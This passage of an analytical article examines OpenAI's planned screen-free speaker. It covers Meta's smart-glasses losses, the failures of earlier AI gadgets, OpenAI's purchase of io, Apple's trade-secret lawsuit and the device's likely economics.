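| --- | --- |
| 2020 | $6.6 billion |
| 2021 | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |

The losses total about $84 billion, and in January 2026 Meta told investors to expect a loss that year similar to 2025's. Meta doesn't report the glasses separately, and headsets and research probably account for much of the total. But a profit of $100 on each of the first 9 million pairs would have recovered only about 1% of the losses. The glasses have therefore passed the tests of sales and continued demand, but not of earning back their cost. Meta can fund the losses from advertising, as Amazon funded the Echo's from its other businesses.

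### Why the glasses sold and the pin did not

The simplest explanation is that Meta's glasses are useful even if their owner never talks to the AI. They block the sun or correct eyesight, play music, take calls and record video. The AI Pin had little to offer when its assistant failed, and it competed with the phone that nearly every buyer already carried. EssilorLuxottica also gave Meta a brand that people wanted to wear and shops where they could try the glasses on.

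Meta's first glasses with EssilorLuxottica, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021 with the same brand, kind of shops and $299 starting price as the later ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that the companies had sold about 300,000 pairs by February 2023 and that fewer than a tenth of the owners used them each month. A famous brand and thousands of shops were therefore not enough to make the glasses succeed.

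The 2023 glasses had a better camera and better sound, and Meta added the AI assistant at about the same time. The AI may have contributed a good deal to sales, but sales figures can't separate its effect from that of the improved camera and speakers, and they don't show how often owners use the assistant.

A wearable camera isn't enough to make a product sell. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, began selling camera sunglasses called Spectacles for $130 in 2016, and in 2017 it took a charge of about $40 million, mostly for unsold stock. Price doesn't explain why Meta's glasses did better than the R1, which was $100 cheaper.

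Poor execution is harder to rule out as a cause. The pin was slow and hot, and a faster, cooler one might have found more buyers. Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone and now designs OpenAI's devices, seems to favour this explanation. In a 2025 interview with Bloomberg he called the AI Pin and the R1 "very poor products". But nobody has yet sold a good standalone AI device in large numbers, so there is no success to compare with these failures.

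A speaker does better on the first test than a pin, because people already keep speakers at home and can use one just to play music. But OpenAI has no equivalent of the Ray-Ban brand or EssilorLuxottica's shops, and its speaker would compete with cheaper ones that many people already own.

### The purchase of io

Tang Tan, who had led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, told Apple in late 2023 that he was leaving, according to Fortune (2026). In 2024 he and other former Apple executives, including Ive, founded io Products to develop AI devices. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion in its own shares, a price that included the stake of about 23% it already held. Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Ive's design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent but took charge of design for OpenAI's products.

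OpenAI has since hired heavily from Apple. Both companies say about 400 former Apple employees have joined OpenAI, though not all of them work on devices. Such a team should understand factories and suppliers much better than a typical AI lab does. But Humane's founders also came from Apple, and Amazon had been selling devices for years before it released the Fire Phone.

The name io led to a lawsuit within weeks. iyO, a start-up developing an AI device worn in the ear, sued Ive and Altman over its trademark, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Apple sues OpenAI in California court over alleged trade secret theft*. In June 2025, a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the io name for competing products. In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it wouldn't use the name for its hardware and wouldn't ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

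### What is known about the speaker

OpenAI has confirmed very little about the product. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg article, quotes an October court filing in which OpenAI says it is developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". Most details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg or The Information.

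| Detail | Who it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI had finished its first prototypes by November 2025 | OpenAI |
| It won't ship a device before the end of February 2027 | OpenAI, in a court filing |
| The first product is a portable speaker with a camera, a battery and moving parts, but no screen | Unnamed sources |
| It is shaped like a doughnut and costs more than $300 | Unnamed sources |
| It could go on sale in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
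| OpenAI is also working on smart glasses and perhaps a lamp | Unnamed sources |

*OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's July report of a speaker with parts that move on their own. *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants it to feel like ChatGPT in physical form. Reports of a doughnut shape came in August, when Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* compared the speaker's size to a puck and reported that OpenAI was positioning it as an "AI-first computer". These articles all rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement doesn't make the details more certain.

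The expected price seems to have risen. The Information's sources put it at $200–300 in February 2026, while *OpenAI's first smart speaker could come with a bizarre doughnut design* (Pandey, 2026) gives $300–400. Moving parts, a camera and a battery add to the cost of a speaker. The Information's February report is also the source for the smart glasses that SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions alongside the possible lamp. The Information's sources didn't expect OpenAI to mass-produce glasses before 2028.

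Apple, a competitor, has given the best public account of OpenAI's manufacturers. It states in a court complaint (Apple, 2026) that OpenAI formed a partnership with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and engaged two other Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, for components. However, the partnership that OpenAI and Foxconn announced in November 2025 was for data-centre equipment, so it doesn't show that Foxconn will assemble the speaker.

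Reports since August have added little about the product. Most of the news has come from the courts.

### Apple's lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer, in a California federal court on July 10, 2026. It accuses them of taking trade secrets, valuable commercial information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential.

Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left for OpenAI in January 2026, used a security flaw to get into Apple's file storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, including a presentation on how Apple manufactures and tests circuit boards. It also alleges that Tan asked job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. Apple's third allegation is that OpenAI or its partners got an Apple supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading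 it into thinking Apple had agreed.

OpenAI denies wanting or using Apple's secrets. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help with files and technical questions after he had left. The messages support OpenAI's point that Apple staff kept consulting him, but they don't explain the alleged downloads from Apple's storage, and OpenAI chose which messages to publish.

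OpenAI also published emails to rebut Apple's claim that it had ignored a warning in February. Apple's outside lawyer had written to OpenAI's general counsel, then emailed again to thank him for a phone call that never happened. The lawyer explained the next day that he had meant the second email for someone else, which implies that he did mean the first for OpenAI's general counsel. The first email's subject line concerned former employees keeping Apple's information, so OpenAI seems to have had some warning, although the published emails don't include the attached letter.

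Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if employees took confidential documents and the company was using them.

On August 3, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply until the trial (Daily Journal, *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI asked the judge, Edward Davila, to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Apple hadn't identified a secret that the law protects. Apple replied that the court should settle this question after seeing the evidence, and that describing the secrets in a public filing would reveal them (MacRumors, 2026).

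The judge has been receptive to Apple so far. On October 13 he ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, though he thought Apple's request to inspect every device and file store that held its secrets went too far. Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples", a narrower accusation than the complaint's claim of misconduct at every level of the company.

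On the day of the hearing, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, adds that OpenAI will copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence. Apple now says OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The order may simply formalize OpenAI's agreement.

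OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple on November 27. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI took confidential information about a new device and the plans for later ones. OpenAI had told the court in October that he sent more than a hundred files to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence for this. OpenAI also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working on its devices, which Apple denies. Even without pressure, a supplier that gets much of its income from Apple has reason to be careful about helping a new competitor.

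### What the lawsuit could do to the speaker

The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). OpenAI could therefore be selling the speaker before a jury decides whether part of it uses Apple's trade secrets. Apple wants a permanent injunction and damages, as JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports. If Apple won, OpenAI might have to change a part or a manufacturing process after building up a large stock of speakers.

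Similar cases have usually ended in a settlement. JURIST cites Apple's lawsuit against the chip start-up Rivos, settled in 2024, and the lawsuit that Google's sister company Waymo brought against Uber over self-driving technology, settled in 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. A payment of that size would be small beside what OpenAI paid for io. Delay is probably the bigger risk, because engineers who have to prove where each idea came from will work more slowly.

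### The case for a device

OpenAI reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software. Apple decides whether another company's assistant can answer to a spoken name on an iPhone or act inside other apps. It also takes up to 30% of the revenue from subscriptions sold through its App Store, though not from those sold on OpenAI's website. Apple has offered ChatGPT through Siri since 2024, but in January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its own next models, so OpenAI can't count on keeping a good position on a competitor's phone.

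OpenAI could decide what the assistant hears, sees and does on a device of its own. A speaker could also learn a household's routines, as Wallace (2026) describes in *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*. Wallace sees the speaker as a competitor to Amazon's Alexa, not the iPhone. That seems right, and it limits how independent the speaker could make OpenAI. People's messages, calendars and photos will still be on their phones, so the speaker will need Apple's and Google's cooperation to use many of them.

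OpenAI also starts with a larger audience than Humane or Rabbit had. In early 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million paying subscribers. It can advertise the speaker to them at almost no cost, and they already know what the assistant does. If 1% of the subscribers bought one at $300, OpenAI would sell 500,000 speakers, fifty times as many devices as Humane shipped. But those sales would bring in $150 million, less than 1% of the $24 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in March 2026.

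### The case against it

Most of those users already have ChatGPT on their phone, with a voice mode, a camera and a screen. They would have to want a second way to use it badly enough to pay more than $300 for a speaker. Amazon has put a generative version of Alexa on speakers that people already own, and Google sells a speaker with its Gemini assistant for about $100.

Apple's first HomePod is a discouraging precedent for OpenAI's speaker. Apple launched it in 2018 at $349, when the company had Ive as head of design, its own shops and one of the world's best-known brands. It cut the price to $299 a year later and stopped making the speaker in 2021, though it kept a $99 version and brought back a larger model in 2023. Reviewers praised the sound but found Siri weak, so OpenAI can argue that its speaker would do better because its assistant is better. The speaker would still have to sell in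 a market where cheap products have done best.

The speaker's camera may put off some buyers. Facebook (now Meta) began selling Portal, a home video-calling screen, in 2018, shortly after a scandal over its handling of personal data, and stopped selling it to consumers in 2022. People do buy Ring doorbells and Meta's glasses, but they know what the cameras on those products are for. A speaker's camera has a less obvious use, and it would be inside the home. OpenAI would need to make clear when the camera is on and what happens to the pictures.

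The speaker would also go on costing OpenAI money after the sale. Suppose OpenAI makes a gross profit of $90 on a $300 speaker, and the owner makes 30 requests a day. If each request costs half a cent to answer, serving the owner costs about $55 a year and uses up the profit within 20 months. At a tenth of a cent per request, it costs about $11 a year. Jalapeño could help lower the cost, but a speaker that watches and listens for much of the day would use far more computing than one that waits for questions.

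A subscription could cover these costs, but reviewers disliked Humane's $24 monthly fee. Buyers who already subscribe to ChatGPT would expect the speaker to work with their existing plan.

OpenAI would have to sell about 72 million speakers to earn back the $6.5 billion price of io, assuming each brings in $90 and ignoring the cost of serving owners. If one buyer in four became a new subscriber for two years at $20 a month, and OpenAI kept half of the fee after its costs, each speaker would bring in another $60 on average, and OpenAI would need to sell about 43 million.

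The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025, from a recording of a staff meeting, that Altman hoped to ship 100 million devices. Meta and EssilorLuxottica needed more than two years to sell their first 9 million pairs of glasses, with an established brand and thousands of shops. OpenAI may be counting on its own glasses and later products to help cover the cost of io, in which case the speaker could sell modestly and still be useful as a first attempt. But it would be worth the loss only if OpenAI learned something from it about what people want from an AI device, and for that, enough owners would have to keep using it.
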